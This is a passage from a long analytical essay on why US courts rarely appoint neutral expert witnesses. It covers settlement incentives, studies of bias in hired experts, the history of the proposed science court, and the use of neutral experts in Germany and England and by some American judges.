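The 89% assumes that doctors' opinions are independent, so it is too high for many questions. Doctors read the same journals, and if the evidence is clear enough that they would all give the same answer, calling ten of them helps a party no more than calling one. Private selection helps a party most when a field is divided, or when a small minority holds an unusual view.

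Some lawyers even hire experts only to stop them working for the other side, a practice known as "parking". Gross knew a San Francisco litigator who organised a conference of the leading experts in a field mainly so that none of them would work for the opposition. An expert hired this way is also no longer available to the judge as a neutral.

### Illustration 2: a 10 million dollar claim

Selection explains why a plaintiff supported by only one doctor in five doesn't ask for a neutral expert. The defendant, supported by the other four, has an incentive to ask, but it doesn't either, partly because the neutral report might go against it.

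Suppose a 10 million dollar claim depends entirely on one technical question. Both sides think the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each of them 1 million. The plaintiff should accept any offer above 4 million, which is the expected award of 5 million less the cost of the trial. The defendant should be willing to pay up to 6 million, so they can settle near 5 million.

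Now suppose the judge appoints a neutral expert, and everyone expects the court to follow the report. Once the report arrives, the claim will be worth either about 10 million or nothing. The average is still 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 million, but neither side can count on that outcome, and together they must also pay the expert's fee.

For a plaintiff with no other wealth, the added risk may matter far more than the fee. In a common textbook model of risk aversion, the benefit of money grows with its square root, so an even chance of 10 million or nothing is worth only as much to this plaintiff as a certain 2.5 million. The plaintiff's lawyer, if paid a third of the award, would be trading about 1.7 million for an even chance of 3.3 million or nothing. A large insurer can absorb the risk of a single case more easily, but if it faces hundreds of similar claims, one damaging neutral report could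 raise the cost of all of them.

This changes when the two sides disagree about their chances. Suppose the plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 80% and the defendant puts it at 30%. The plaintiff wants at least 7 million and the defendant will pay no more than 4 million, so they cannot settle. If each side also believes that a neutral expert would probably agree with it, both should welcome one. Cecil and Willging found a few cases like this, including three in which the parties wanted to settle and said they needed an independent assessment to do so. The parties paid the expert and were the main beneficiaries.

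Even a party that expects to win may seldom ask for a neutral expert, because it can expect to win without being confident that the science supports it. A plaintiff may expect to win because its expert is charming and the defendant's is not, and it would then not want a neutral expert to testify.

The same arithmetic explains why a judge can sometimes bring about a settlement just by threatening to appoint an expert. The threat turns a negotiable claim into a gamble that both sides would rather avoid by settling first. One judge told Cecil and Willging that when he pointed out to the parties that their positions were "all or nothing" and what they were risking, they generally revised their view of the case. Another said the power had an "in terrorem" effect because lawyers knew he was willing to use it, so he did not have to mention it every time. A third found that parties were more inclined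 to settle if they knew the jury would learn who had appointed the expert.

Judges who had appointed experts more than once were particularly likely to consider settlement when deciding whether to appoint one. Of the 19 who answered the question, nine said the prospect of settlement counted in favour of an appointment, and two more gave it secondary weight. Four said a serious prospect of settlement would lead them not to appoint anyone, and four said it made no difference. An expert's actual report may do less to bring about a settlement than the threat of one. According to a review that Gross cites, cases that courts referred to neutral medical panels were more likely to go to trial than other cases. Courts may well have referred the disputes that were hardest to settle, so this does not show that the reports prevented settlements, but it is little evidence that they reliably produce them.

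### Why doesn't the side with the stronger case ask?

Economists have an argument that parties should ask for neutral experts much more often than they do. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it about sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and proof costs nothing. If no seller offers proof, buyers will assume average quality and pay 50. Every seller whose goods are better than 50 then gains by proving it. The sellers who stay silent now have an average quality of 25, so buyers pay them 25, and every seller above 25 gains by offering proof. This continues until only the seller with the worst goods stays silent. Buyers can therefore treat silence as a sign of the worst quality, and nobody has to force sellers to disclose.

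In theory, a party with a strong case should ask for a neutral expert to prove it, and the judge should then suspect any party that doesn't ask. This argument depends on several conditions, and most of them fail in a lawsuit. One judge who had practised as a trial lawyer found the argument appealing and said he would now consider using the rule if he were in private practice, because it would be powerful to tell a judge that "any neutral expert we find will agree with our side". But other former trial lawyers told Cecil and Willging that they would never have suggested a court-appointed expert when they were practising.

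The sellers know the quality of their goods, but a party often doesn't know what a neutral expert would say. Its lawyer has mostly heard from people the lawyer chose. Suppose the lawyer starts out thinking that any share of the field, from none to all, is equally likely to agree with the client. The first expert agrees, and the lawyer stops looking. The chance that the next expert will agree is then (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two in three, by a standard result in probability. That is encouraging but not enough to risk a case on. A lawyer who has consulted ten experts and been refused by nine has a much better idea of what a neutral expert would say, and will not ask for one.

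The sellers' proof is also free and never wrong, whereas a neutral expert charges a fee, may make a mistake, and answers questions that the judge has framed. A party must also ask for a neutral expert before it knows what the expert will conclude. It should do so only if the expert is more likely to agree with it than the court is without one. In the first illustration, four in five doctors agree with the defendant. If the defendant has an even chance of winning against a persuasive opposing witness, a decisive neutral expert would raise that chance to 80%. On a $10 million claim, that would save it $3 million on average, far more than any likely fee. But if the defendant already expects to win with 80% probability, it gains nothing by asking.

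So even after allowing for the fee and a good deal of risk, a party should still ask if most of the field agrees with it and the court cannot see that. Such parties would be more likely to ask if silence counted against them, but it seldom does. Jurors are unlikely to know that the parties could have requested a neutral expert. Judges know, but requests are so rare that they can infer almost nothing from the absence of one, and Rule 706 does not require them to hold silence against anyone. Usually neither side asks, and they cannot both have the weaker case. As long as most lawyers never ask, a lawyer with a good case is not penalized for staying silent too.

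Lawyers may also have their own reasons not to ask. They choose and prepare a hired expert and decide whether the expert will testify at all, whereas a neutral expert takes part of the case out of their control. One judge said lawyers fear the court's power to appoint an expert. Another, who appointed experts only with the parties' consent, said plaintiffs or their lawyers generally objected because an expert would "reduce the value of their case". In the second illustration, a neutral report left the average value unchanged. A lawyer who expects the value to fall must believe that the client is doing better with hired experts than they would with a neutral one.

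### Do hired experts lean towards the side that hired them?

Parties can get a favourable opinion by choosing an expert who already favours their side. The expert's opinion may then shift further towards that side after hiring, which would give parties another reason to prefer their own expert to a neutral one. These two effects are hard to separate using ordinary court records, because the lawyers have already chosen the experts. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues separated them in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about who had hired them.

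Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the experiment. The researchers offered free training in two common tools for assessing offenders, and 118 practitioners from 15 states signed up. In return, they agreed to come back a few weeks later and score case files for what they thought was a real justice agency, at 100 dollars a file. The 108 who returned each met a lawyer for about 15 minutes. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence, and tailored his talk to match. They then scored files from real past cases, not knowing that everyone had the same ones. Only four guessed that they were being deceived.

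The prosecution group scored the three main cases about three points higher on average than the defence group on the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, in which an expert rates an offender's psychopathic traits. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which is large by psychology's usual standards.

The researchers also compared every pairing of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, since a court would normally hear one of each. In 29% of the pairings, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Measurement error alone would produce a gap that large in that direction in fewer than 3% of pairings. In research settings, two raters score the same person within two points of each other 92% of the time. The checklist's usual threshold for concern is 30, and a six-point difference can move an offender across it.

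The second tool, the Static-99, estimates the risk that a sex offender will reoffend and leaves less to the expert's judgment. The groups differed in the same direction on this tool, but by less. The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes towards sex offenders did not explain the differences on either tool. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every expert favored the side that hired them.

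All the participants earned the same rate, and one short meeting with a lawyer was enough to make the groups' scores differ. The effect might be larger in real cases, where the lawyer also chooses the expert and may hire the same person again. The experiment had no group that believed it was working for a court, so it cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

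In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 people with knowledge of credibility assessment a summary of a German child sexual abuse case. They told each participant that the defence, the lawyer for the alleged victim's side, or the court had retained them. The groups did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the child's statement, but the defence group put more emphasis than the alleged victim's group on points that undermined it. Using a structured method to weigh rival explanations made no significant difference. The participants, more than half of them students, took part online for a small voucher, so the client's influence was probably weaker than in a real case. Earlier experiments of this kind also had mixed results, and one tried to induce a bias towards the client and failed. People seem to lean towards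 the side that retains them, but how much depends on the task and the setting.

Some experts also choose sides before anyone hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take death-penalty cases from the defence, or from the defence and the court, but not from the prosecution. As a group, these 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone. No one in the survey would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence.

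Neal's survey also gives defence lawyers a reason to worry about neutral experts. The 42 psychologists who would refuse all such cases opposed the death penalty more than the 140 who would accept any. The difference was modest, at 2.7 against 3.3 on a nine-point scale where higher scores mean more support, but it means that a judge looking for a willing expert chooses from a group somewhat more favourable to the death penalty than the profession as a whole.

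### The case for hired experts

The best arguments for party-commissioned experts start from the premise that such experts are partial. Gross, who wants to change the system, grants that it leaves investigation to the people with the strongest incentive to be thorough. A company facing a $10 million claim will look very hard for flaws in the plaintiff's science, and a neutral expert with a fixed fee and a teaching job may not look as hard. Hess reports similar criticisms of legal systems in which the judge leads the inquiry. A judge who takes an active part early may form an opinion that later evidence cannot change, and the examination may be less rigorous if nobody is trying to make the best argument for each side.

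Trial lawyers also object that a neutral expert has too much power. In Gross's summary of their case, the judge lends prestige to one witness, who becomes almost impossible for the parties to contradict and in effect takes over the jury's job. The danger is worst in a field with two opposing camps, where the choice of expert may decide the answer. Keith Findley, a law professor quoted in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Is an adversarial justice system compatible with good science?*, thinks court-appointed experts can sometimes reduce bias, but warns against assuming they are truly neutral.

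This dispute depends on how well courts can choose between opposing experts, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a neutral expert is right nine times in ten and the court always follows the expert. The court will then get one case in ten wrong because nobody corrected the expert's error. Suppose instead that each side hires an expert, and that in every case one of the two is right. The court now does better only if it picks the right one more than nine times in ten.

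The advice that trial lawyers give each other offers little reassurance that cross-examination helps the court pick the right expert. Gross quotes Irving Younger, a law professor who said he had a "religious faith in jurors" but also taught lawyers to pay attention to an expert's appearance. In a 1960 case, Younger discredited a psychiatrist who looked like Richard Nixon by asking the jury which of the two experts they would buy a used car from. Melvin Belli, a celebrated trial lawyer, thought that jurors choose between doctors mostly on courtroom manner and personality. These anecdotes come from people who made a living by persuading juries, and they don't show how often juries get the science right, but they do suggest that nine times in ten is a high standard for cross-examination to meet.

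Cross-examination may not catch a neutral expert's mistakes either. Of the 20 judges who described a neutral expert's testimony to Cecil and Willging, 15 said that at least one party had cross-examined the expert. None of them suggested that this had unsettled the expert. The experts may have been right, or the lawyers may have had little material to challenge them with.

How much an unchallenged error matters also depends on the type of case. *John H. Wigmore on the Abolition of Partisan Experts*, an article about an early critic of hired experts, concludes that an open but honest contest of opinions is most useful in criminal trials, and that court-appointed experts may suit civil and family cases better. Rule 706 lets the parties bring their own experts even when the court appoints one, but this does little to protect a party that cannot afford to hire one.

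## Why was the science court never established?

A judge can appoint a neutral expert over the parties' objections. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, wanted something comparable for public policy, where nobody has that power. Governments often had to decide about a new technology before scientists agreed on the facts, and relied on advisory committees. Kantrowitz thought committee members often arrived with their minds made up and had little public accountability.

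In a 1967 article, Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment". Scientists would settle the factual part of a decision separately from its moral and political part. The judges would be different people from the advocates, and they would publish their conclusions. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), a history of the idea, reports that the article attracted little attention. Kantrowitz tried again in 1975, adding cross-examination and a permanent group of distinguished judges.

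By then Allan Mazur, an engineer turned sociologist, had independently reached nearly the same idea. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) recalls that the New York Times carried an advertisement one day listing hundreds of scientists who opposed nuclear power, and another day carried one listing hundreds who supported it. Technical experts seemed to him no more reliable than psychiatrists testifying in court.

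In 1976, President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force chaired by Kantrowitz, with Mazur as a member. *Pursuing Transparency Through Science Courts* (Field, 2000) quotes the main provisions of its report. Advocates for each side would argue before a panel of scientist judges and cross-examine each other, while a referee kept order. The judges would be established experts in neighbouring fields who had done no research in the disputed area and had no evident bias. They would publish findings of fact but make no policy recommendations. The task force had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" and promised only a defensible technical basis for urgent decisions.

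### The procedure applied to power lines

Mazur tried out the first stages on a real dispute. In the 1970s, citizens' groups in upstate New York and Minnesota opposed new high-voltage power lines, partly because they feared the electromagnetic fields. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, of the Veterans Administration Hospital in Syracuse, had argued at public hearings that the fields might be dangerous, and four other experts had argued that they were not. The two sides had had almost no direct contact in three years of controversy. Mazur wrote to all six experts and offered to act as a nonpartisan referee.

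*Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes what followed. Marino and Becker were disputants, but Mazur worked independently of them during the exercise. He began by asking for a list of disputed facts. Marino and Becker claimed that such fields can cause biological effects in people, that the fields from power lines are likely to, and that nobody can show that the likely effects are harmless.

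The other experts called this vague and untestable, with some reason. "Biological effects" covers almost anything, "likely" has no threshold, and refuting "can" would require proving that no effect is possible. The exchange also cleared up Marino and Becker's mistaken belief that one of their opponents thought weak fields could not affect the body at all. He told Mazur that he had never held that view.

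Marino and Becker then rewrote their list to claim that people who lived with the field of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from other people in growth, stress, heart and nerve function, and behaviour. They gave examples of what to measure for each. Two of the four opposing experts found this specific enough to deny. A third still thought it almost impossible to judge, and asked for the strength of the field, the length of exposure and a complete list of measurements. The fourth did not comment.

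The request for a complete list was a good one. Marino and Becker had named about 18 measurements. Even if the fields had no effect, testing 18 independent measurements at the usual 5% significance level would give about a 60% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁸) of finding at least one significant difference. Without a complete list, Marino and Becker could also keep proposing new measurements if the first 18 showed nothing.

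Mazur stopped there, satisfied that a referee could isolate the factual questions. In a full science court, statements both sides accepted would have gone straight into the report. A panel, perhaps of physiologists and statisticians, would have heard arguments about the rest. One side might have asked how many exposed people anyone had studied, and the other whether animal results applied to farmers. The judges would have ruled on the claims the evidence could settle, listed those it could not, and perhaps suggested research. New York's Public Service Commission would still have decided whether to allow the line.

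No hearing followed, because the experts who thought the lines safe refused to take part. One called the adversary approach "anti-science", and another objected to Marino personally, describing his arguments as "sophistic". A third thought a hearing might lend Marino's arguments credibility they did not deserve, and a fourth feared that an untried court might contradict the National Academy of Sciences and disrupt the country's electricity supply.

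These reasons are partly self-serving, but they have some merit. A debate with one advocate on each side can hide the fact that most experts are on one side, as in the earlier example of the geologists. Mazur and colleagues thought the main reason was political, since the experts saw little point in joining a debate that was more likely to help their opponents. In every trial Mazur knew of, the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be prodded. That is only a handful of cases, but litigants with something to lose similarly avoid neutral experts.

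### The national test and the Minnesota dispute

For a few months, a national test of the science court looked likely. About 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters met at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976 to discuss the task force's plan. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as the best-known critic but came to endorse a test. Both presidential candidates had endorsed the general idea, and 28 leaders of scientific organisations had done so by January 1977. The National Science Foundation was reportedly preparing to invite bids.

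Then Jimmy Carter replaced Ford, and the plan faded. Mazur says the new White House had other priorities but was not hostile. Kantrowitz, quoted by Field, says it was easy to get promises from presidential campaigns, but elected officials had no interest in something that would limit their freedom to state the facts as they liked. Both men were disappointed advocates of the court. Mazur's explanation is enough to account for the plan fading in 1977, though Kantrowitz's may help explain why no later president took up the idea.

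The Minnesota dispute came closer to a full hearing. Two electricity cooperatives wanted to run a power line across farmland in the west of the state. MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020) recounts that the farmers fought the line at government hearings and in court, and turned to more confrontational protests when that failed. In 1977 the new governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court. A small grant paid for a mediator to negotiate the terms, and the National Science Foundation would have considered a larger grant if the two sides had agreed. The attempt was over by the spring of 1978 without an agreement.

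The protesters called for both a science court and a halt to construction in a December 1977 issue of their newsletter, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*. A halt would have made a hearing more attractive to the farmers and more expensive for the utilities, so the demand probably made negotiations harder.

The farmers also resented having to sell rights of way across their land, and doubted that the utilities served the public. A finding that the electromagnetic fields were harmless would have settled neither objection. Opposition to Perpich was strong enough that Alice Tripp, a farmer and protester, ran against him in the 1978 Democratic primary. Her running mate was Mike Casper, a physicist and one of the science court's leading critics. They won 20% of the vote (Tripp 1980, *Farmers Topple Towers*).

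Critics took Minnesota as proof that the idea would never work. Kantrowitz replied that nobody had tried a science court there, only threatened one, and other supporters said the proposal had come too late in the dispute. *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (Banks, 1980), a case study of the attempt, concludes that a science court could help with a narrow regulatory question on which scientists disagree, but not after the controversy has become public. This is a large exception, because politicians rarely feel the need for a science court until a dispute is public.

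### Hearings that did take place

Jurs reports that Kantrowitz claimed two successes from the same years. Kantrowitz said the threat of a science court had brought together the two sides in the dispute over routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and that professional societies had then changed their recommendation. He also said the predecessor of the US Department of Energy had used the procedure to evaluate competing proposals for fusion reactors.

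If he described it accurately, the fusion case is the most informative one. The agency that wanted the answer held the hearing itself and planned to act on the result. The rival designers presumably wanted the agency's support, so they had a strong reason to take part. Nobody in Minnesota had similar leverage over both the farmers and the utilities.

The other hearings took place at universities. Kantrowitz ran several at Berkeley and Dartmouth, on the health effects of chemicals leaking at Love Canal in New York State and on whether the "Star Wars" missile defence system was feasible. Students and members of the public attended, and the hearings resembled seminars more than trials. Mazur thought they worked well, though they did not directly affect any permit or contract.

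Mazur found that once the experts had compared their claims point by point, they disagreed about far less than anyone had expected. The few remaining disputes were always ones that the existing data could not settle, so judges could only have said that nobody knew. He therefore decided that the procedure needed only a referee, who would help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about.

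Field was not convinced. He pointed out that people who benefit from the status quo usually bargain only when they might otherwise lose, and that somebody with the authority to declare the evidence inadequate may be essential. Mazur's experience with the power-line experts supports Field. They were willing to criticise a list by post, but Mazur had no way to get them to a debate.

### Were the critics right?

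The critics' serious objections do not explain why willing sponsors failed to hold a single full hearing. Perpich accepted the idea but could not get the disputants to agree, and some people who doubted a permanent science court would work were happy to see an experiment.

Many critics thought that nobody could separate facts from values. Casper argued that even choosing which factual questions to ask involves political judgment. A 1993 report from Vice President Al Gore's office dismissed the science court largely on these grounds. Kantrowitz answers in *The Separation of Facts and Values* (1995) that "you can better separate facts and values if you try", and suggests that Gore did not wish to try. Mazur's reply is more useful. He says that values shared by everyone in the dispute do no harm, and that a referee needs to remove only blatant value judgments. In his experience this was never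 a serious problem. For example, people could ask whether the Love Canal chemicals had made residents ill without deciding what anyone owed them.

That reply works for the choice of question but less well for the standard of proof. *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions* (Cranor, 1993) makes the best version of the objection on this second point. In an invented example, 20 out of 1,000 people exposed to a chemical fall ill, compared with 10 out of 1,000 unexposed people. If the chemical were harmless, the chance of a gap at least that large would be about 7% by a standard test. Judges would therefore find a significant effect if they used a 10% threshold, but not if they used the conventional 5%. Choosing between the thresholds is a policy question, because it depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with failing to detect a harmful chemical.

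The judges could avoid the choice by reporting that illness had doubled and that chance might explain it, and leaving the rest to the regulator. Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, recommends something similar, with the uncertainty labelled, quantified where possible, and any assumptions disclosed. Cranor expects such a report to be nearly unintelligible to non-specialists. He also doubts that opposing scientists would agree on how dangerous a low dose is to humans when the evidence comes from animals. They might agree only on the number of tumours. But Cranor is writing about cancer-causing chemicals, and he grants that the separation is easier in many other disputes. His argument is a good reason to keep a science court away from some questions, or to expect modest answers from it, but not a good reason never to hold one.

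Others feared that a ruling would carry too much authority. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin worried that readers would treat the findings as definitive and overlook the qualifications. Some critics thought that scientists with minority views would lose their funding, and some mentioned Galileo and Orwell's *1984*. The task force answered that the findings would be provisional and advisory, but newspapers could still have printed the verdict without the caveats. Mazur hoped that dropping the judges would satisfy these critics.

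The name made this fear worse. Kantrowitz never liked "science court", which as far as Mazur knows came from a snide February 1976 article by the journalist Daniel Greenberg. The New York Times soon ran a cartoon of laboratory instruments in judges' robes, and critics began writing about a "supreme court" of science. Kantrowitz later said that accepting the term was a mistake, and Mazur says it caused trouble almost from the start. But the 28 scientific leaders gave their endorsements nearly a year after the name appeared, so the name can hardly have been fatal to the proposal. It may even have helped with publicity. When Martin proposed a more modest set of procedures for existing agencies, a friend warned him that nobody would interview him about it.

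A more practical objection was that the procedure would take too many resources. Martin thought the full version suited only a few questions of great national importance. Trial-like hearings can take years even on small questions. Field cites a federal hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5% or 90% peanuts, which lasted more than ten years and produced over 7,700 pages of transcript.

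Another weakness was that the findings had no legal standing, so no agency had to heed them. Kantrowitz chose this deliberately to keep scientists from making policy. Mazur and colleagues hoped that a credible report would sway undecided members of the public. Kantrowitz hoped that scientists would enforce a new norm that anyone who addressed the public or officials on a policy matter must answer questions from expert opponents. The power-line experts had spoken publicly in this way but still declined to face Marino.

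### Later revivals

Most later proposals have moved the idea into the legal system. Jurs wants Congress to create a federal court with expert judges for the most complex scientific cases. Jurs also describes earlier plans for expert tribunals and for a panel on hazardous substances. Such a court could order people to appear, but Congress would have to create it, and none of the earlier plans got as much attention as Kantrowitz's. In *Who Wants Stricter Rules?*, Constantin makes a smaller proposal, suggesting that professional associations publish a protocol that anyone could use to set up a science court to investigate research fraud.

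The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposed a version that is closer to the original but more democratic. In Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, she replaces the scientist judges with a jury of randomly selected citizens. Experts argue for each side and cross-examine each other, and then the jury decides the policy question itself, using its own values. Her example in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022) is whether Covid-19 policy should be strict or looser.

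Using a jury avoids the argument about facts and values, because the jury is supposed to use both. Refusals may also do less damage, since hundreds of scientists could speak for either side of a debate about lockdowns, whereas Mazur had only four experts to approach on one side of his. But officials who dislike the jury's answer could still ignore it, unless a law prevented them. Stern (2022), in *Review of Politics and Expertise*, thinks the revival raises difficult questions and may seem far-fetched.

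The science court's sponsors included the White House, a governor and much of the scientific establishment, but they never got a full hearing on a contested public question. Nobody had to attend, so a hearing depended on the consent of people who might lose by it. When the power-line experts were slow to answer Mazur's letters, he could only send a reminder. Officials also didn't have to use the findings. A judge, by contrast, can appoint an expert under Rule 706 without the parties' consent, and often decides the case too, so the expert's report goes to someone who must reach a decision.

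## Where are neutral experts used routinely, and what is different there?

American judges can appoint an expert without the parties' consent but seldom do, whereas German judges do so routinely. In a German civil case, a judge who needs expert evidence selects the expert, and the parties' own experts play a minor part. John Langbein's *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985) describes this practice and reports that American trial lawyers call their experts "saxophones", because the lawyer plays the tune. German judges want a measured and impartial expert, who would be of little use to either side in an American case.

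### How German courts get their experts

The judge reads the parties' written claims, decides which disputed facts need expertise, and writes the question for the expert. The parties can suggest names, and if they agree on someone, the judge has to appoint that person. Otherwise the judge chooses, preferably from specialists whom a chamber of commerce or similar body has certified. Certified specialists generally have to accept the appointment. A party can object to an expert on the same grounds as to a judge. The expert sends the court a written report, and the parties can comment on it and question the expert at a hearing. The judge can order another report if the first still seems inadequate.

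The parties pay for these experts, as they do in an ordinary American civil case, but refusing to pay has different consequences. The party that has to prove the disputed point usually advances the money to the court, which pays the expert at rates set by law. The losing party bears the cost in the end. If the advance isn't paid, the court can go ahead without the expert, and the party that should have paid it will probably lose the point. Under Rule 706, by contrast, a party that refuses to pay may be delaying a witness who would damage its case. Neutral experts can therefore be used even when the parties pay, provided that the court collects the money first and refusing to pay hurts the party that refuses.

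German judges also avoid the American problem of realizing too late that they need an expert. German civil cases have no jury, and judges can take evidence over several hearings, so they can wait for an expert's report.

Langbein's critics doubted that he had shown how well the German system works. Ronald Allen and three colleagues replied in 1988 with an article whose subtitle included "A Plea for More Details and Fewer Generalities". Langbein had mostly described the rules and the incentives they create, rather than measured whether German courts get more cases right.

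German lawyers complain that the court-appointed expert can become the "secret judge" when the judge doesn't understand the subject. A party can hire a private expert to challenge the report, and many do in important cases. The court treats the private report as part of that party's argument, though it is supposed to address any serious contradiction between the two experts.

An expert who depends on courts for work may also want to please judges. In a survey of court experts in Bavaria that Jordan and Gresser published in 2014, roughly a quarter said that a court had at least occasionally signalled which way it expected the report to go. The survey relied on volunteers' memories, and the signals may not have changed the experts' opinions. But it suggests that having judges choose the experts may replace dependence on the parties with dependence on judges.

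The European Union's courts in Luxembourg have rules for appointing neutral experts and many judges from countries where the practice is normal, but *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (Sidak, 2013) reports that they very rarely appoint one. It cites a count of 25 cases in the courts' history up to 2008. Sidak, an American economist who has been a court's neutral expert himself, thinks that, at least in competition cases, this is because the courts mostly review decisions of the European Commission. The Commission has already done its own economic analysis, and the judges don't want to appoint an economist to second-guess it.

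### England's single joint expert

England is a closer comparison for the United States because its courts are adversarial and litigants there used to hire their own experts, much as American litigants do. In the mid-1990s, Lord Woolf, a senior judge, reviewed civil justice and concluded that opposing experts were a major source of cost and delay. He proposed much wider use of neutral experts, but this met more opposition than any of his other proposals, and the rules that followed in 1999 were a compromise.

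Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party needs the court's permission to use expert evidence, and the expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. The court can also order the two sides to use a single joint expert. If they cannot agree on one, the court can choose from a list they have prepared or set another method of selection. Each side may send the expert instructions, with a copy to its opponent, and may put written questions about the report. Both sides are liable for the fee unless the court orders otherwise.

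In smaller cases, a court that allows expert evidence will normally allow only one expert on each issue, mainly to limit cost. If each side in a £15,000 dispute paid its own expert £1,500, the two would cost 20% of the amount in dispute. A shared expert at the same fee would cost 10%. In a £10 million dispute, saving £1,500 hardly matters, and the parties have much more to lose from one person's mistake. English judges are more willing to allow separate experts in large cases, especially where specialists hold a range of views. So single joint experts are most common where a party would gain least from shopping for a favourable expert.

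In *Emerging Findings* (2001), the Lord Chancellor's Department thought that single joint experts were working well and had probably helped make litigation less adversarial. The department was reviewing its own government's reform after less than two years. The courts do not publish a regular count of single joint experts, so there is no English figure to compare with the American estimate of about one appointment per 200 trials.

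In personal injury claims, a doctor whom both sides accept may still be the claimant's own expert. The claimant's lawyer usually proposes several doctors before the lawsuit starts, and the defendant can object to any of them. The claimant alone then instructs one of the remaining doctors. In *Carlson v Townsend* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that such a doctor is not a single joint expert, and that the claimant can withhold an unwelcome report from the defendant.

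Parties can also hire a private adviser, sometimes called a shadow expert, to help them draft questions for the joint expert. They normally don't have to disclose this, so it is hard to say how many do it. A party that is unhappy with the joint report can ask to call its own expert. The Court of Appeal said in *Daniels v Walker* (2000) that a judge should be open to this if the party's reasons are not fanciful and the amount at stake justifies the expense. This makes a joint expert less worrying, because a party can respond to a bad report, but it also means that some disputes end up with three experts.

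England nevertheless weakens the idea that neutral experts are incompatible with an adversarial system. English lawyers still choose the witnesses, prepare the case and cross-examine. Since 1999, however, they have needed permission to use an expert of their own, so the party that wants one has to justify it, whereas in the United States the judge has to justify using a neutral expert.

### American judges who made it a habit

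An American judge can set a similar default in a single courtroom. Carl Rubin, a federal judge in Ohio, had many asbestos cases in which the medical experts contradicted each other about whether the plaintiff had an asbestos-related disease. He made a neutral medical expert a standard part of preparing such cases for trial. He was the only judge in the 1988 survey who had made more than twenty appointments.

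Cecil and Willging describe how Rubin presented the expert to the jury. Rubin called the witness himself and asked only what the expert had done to prepare, whether the expert had an opinion about the plaintiff having an asbestos-related disease, and what that opinion was. The side most hurt by the answer could then cross-examine. In six other jury trials Cecil and Willging looked at, the judge asked the court's expert no questions and left the presentation to the parties.

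In the asbestos cases mentioned earlier, juries agreed with the court's expert 13 times out of 16. If the verdicts had been decided by coin toss, they would have matched the expert's view that often only about 1% of the time, but the juries might have reached many of the same verdicts without the expert.

Most of the usual obstacles were small in Rubin's courtroom. He knew from the start that the medical question would come up, and he could use the same kind of doctor and the same three questions each time. Once he had worked out the procedure, another appointment took little extra effort, and lawyers knew what to expect. Repetition alone was probably not enough, because New York's panel of neutral doctors also had a steady supply of injury cases, yet judges there seldom used it. The difference seems to be that Rubin appointed an expert whenever the doctors disagreed, while the New York judges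 had to decide case by case whether to appoint one.

The silicone breast implant litigation involved even more repetition. By the mid-1990s, more than 20,000 federal implant lawsuits had reached one judge, Sam Pointer in Alabama, for joint handling before trial. Many of the women suing said silicone had given them diseases of the immune system or connective tissue, such as lupus. Whether silicone can cause such diseases is a scientific question with the same answer in every case. In 1996 Pointer used Rule 706 to appoint a panel of four scientists from immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology. A separate committee had helped him find candidates.

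Reisinger distinguishes between using neutral experts to help judges decide which testimony to admit and using them to give juries a reference point. The panel could do both. It could do so outside Alabama too, because the scientists recorded their testimony on video for the courts that would try the individual cases.

The panel took about two years and cost around $800,000, which would have been far too much for most single lawsuits but came to about $40 each for 20,000. In late 1998 the scientists reported that the existing studies did not show that implants caused the diseases. Their report clearly strengthened the manufacturers' position in the remaining cases, but it is hard to say by how much, because other epidemiological studies had been producing similar results for several years and an Institute of Medicine committee reached a similar conclusion in 1999. The panel also came too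 late to affect much of the money, since Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy in 1995, before Pointer appointed anyone. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) examined the process for the Federal Judicial Center.

The plaintiffs' lawyers challenged even this panel's neutrality. They discovered that one member had financial dealings with a defendant, Bristol-Myers Squibb, while he was serving, and asked Pointer to throw out the panel's work. Pointer refused, finding no sign that the payments had influenced the report.

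### One expert and two patent cases

Richard Posner, an appeals court judge in Chicago, had been urging trial judges to appoint neutral experts since at least 1994. When he sat as a trial judge, he nominated Sidak as the neutral expert on damages in two patent cases, with very different results.

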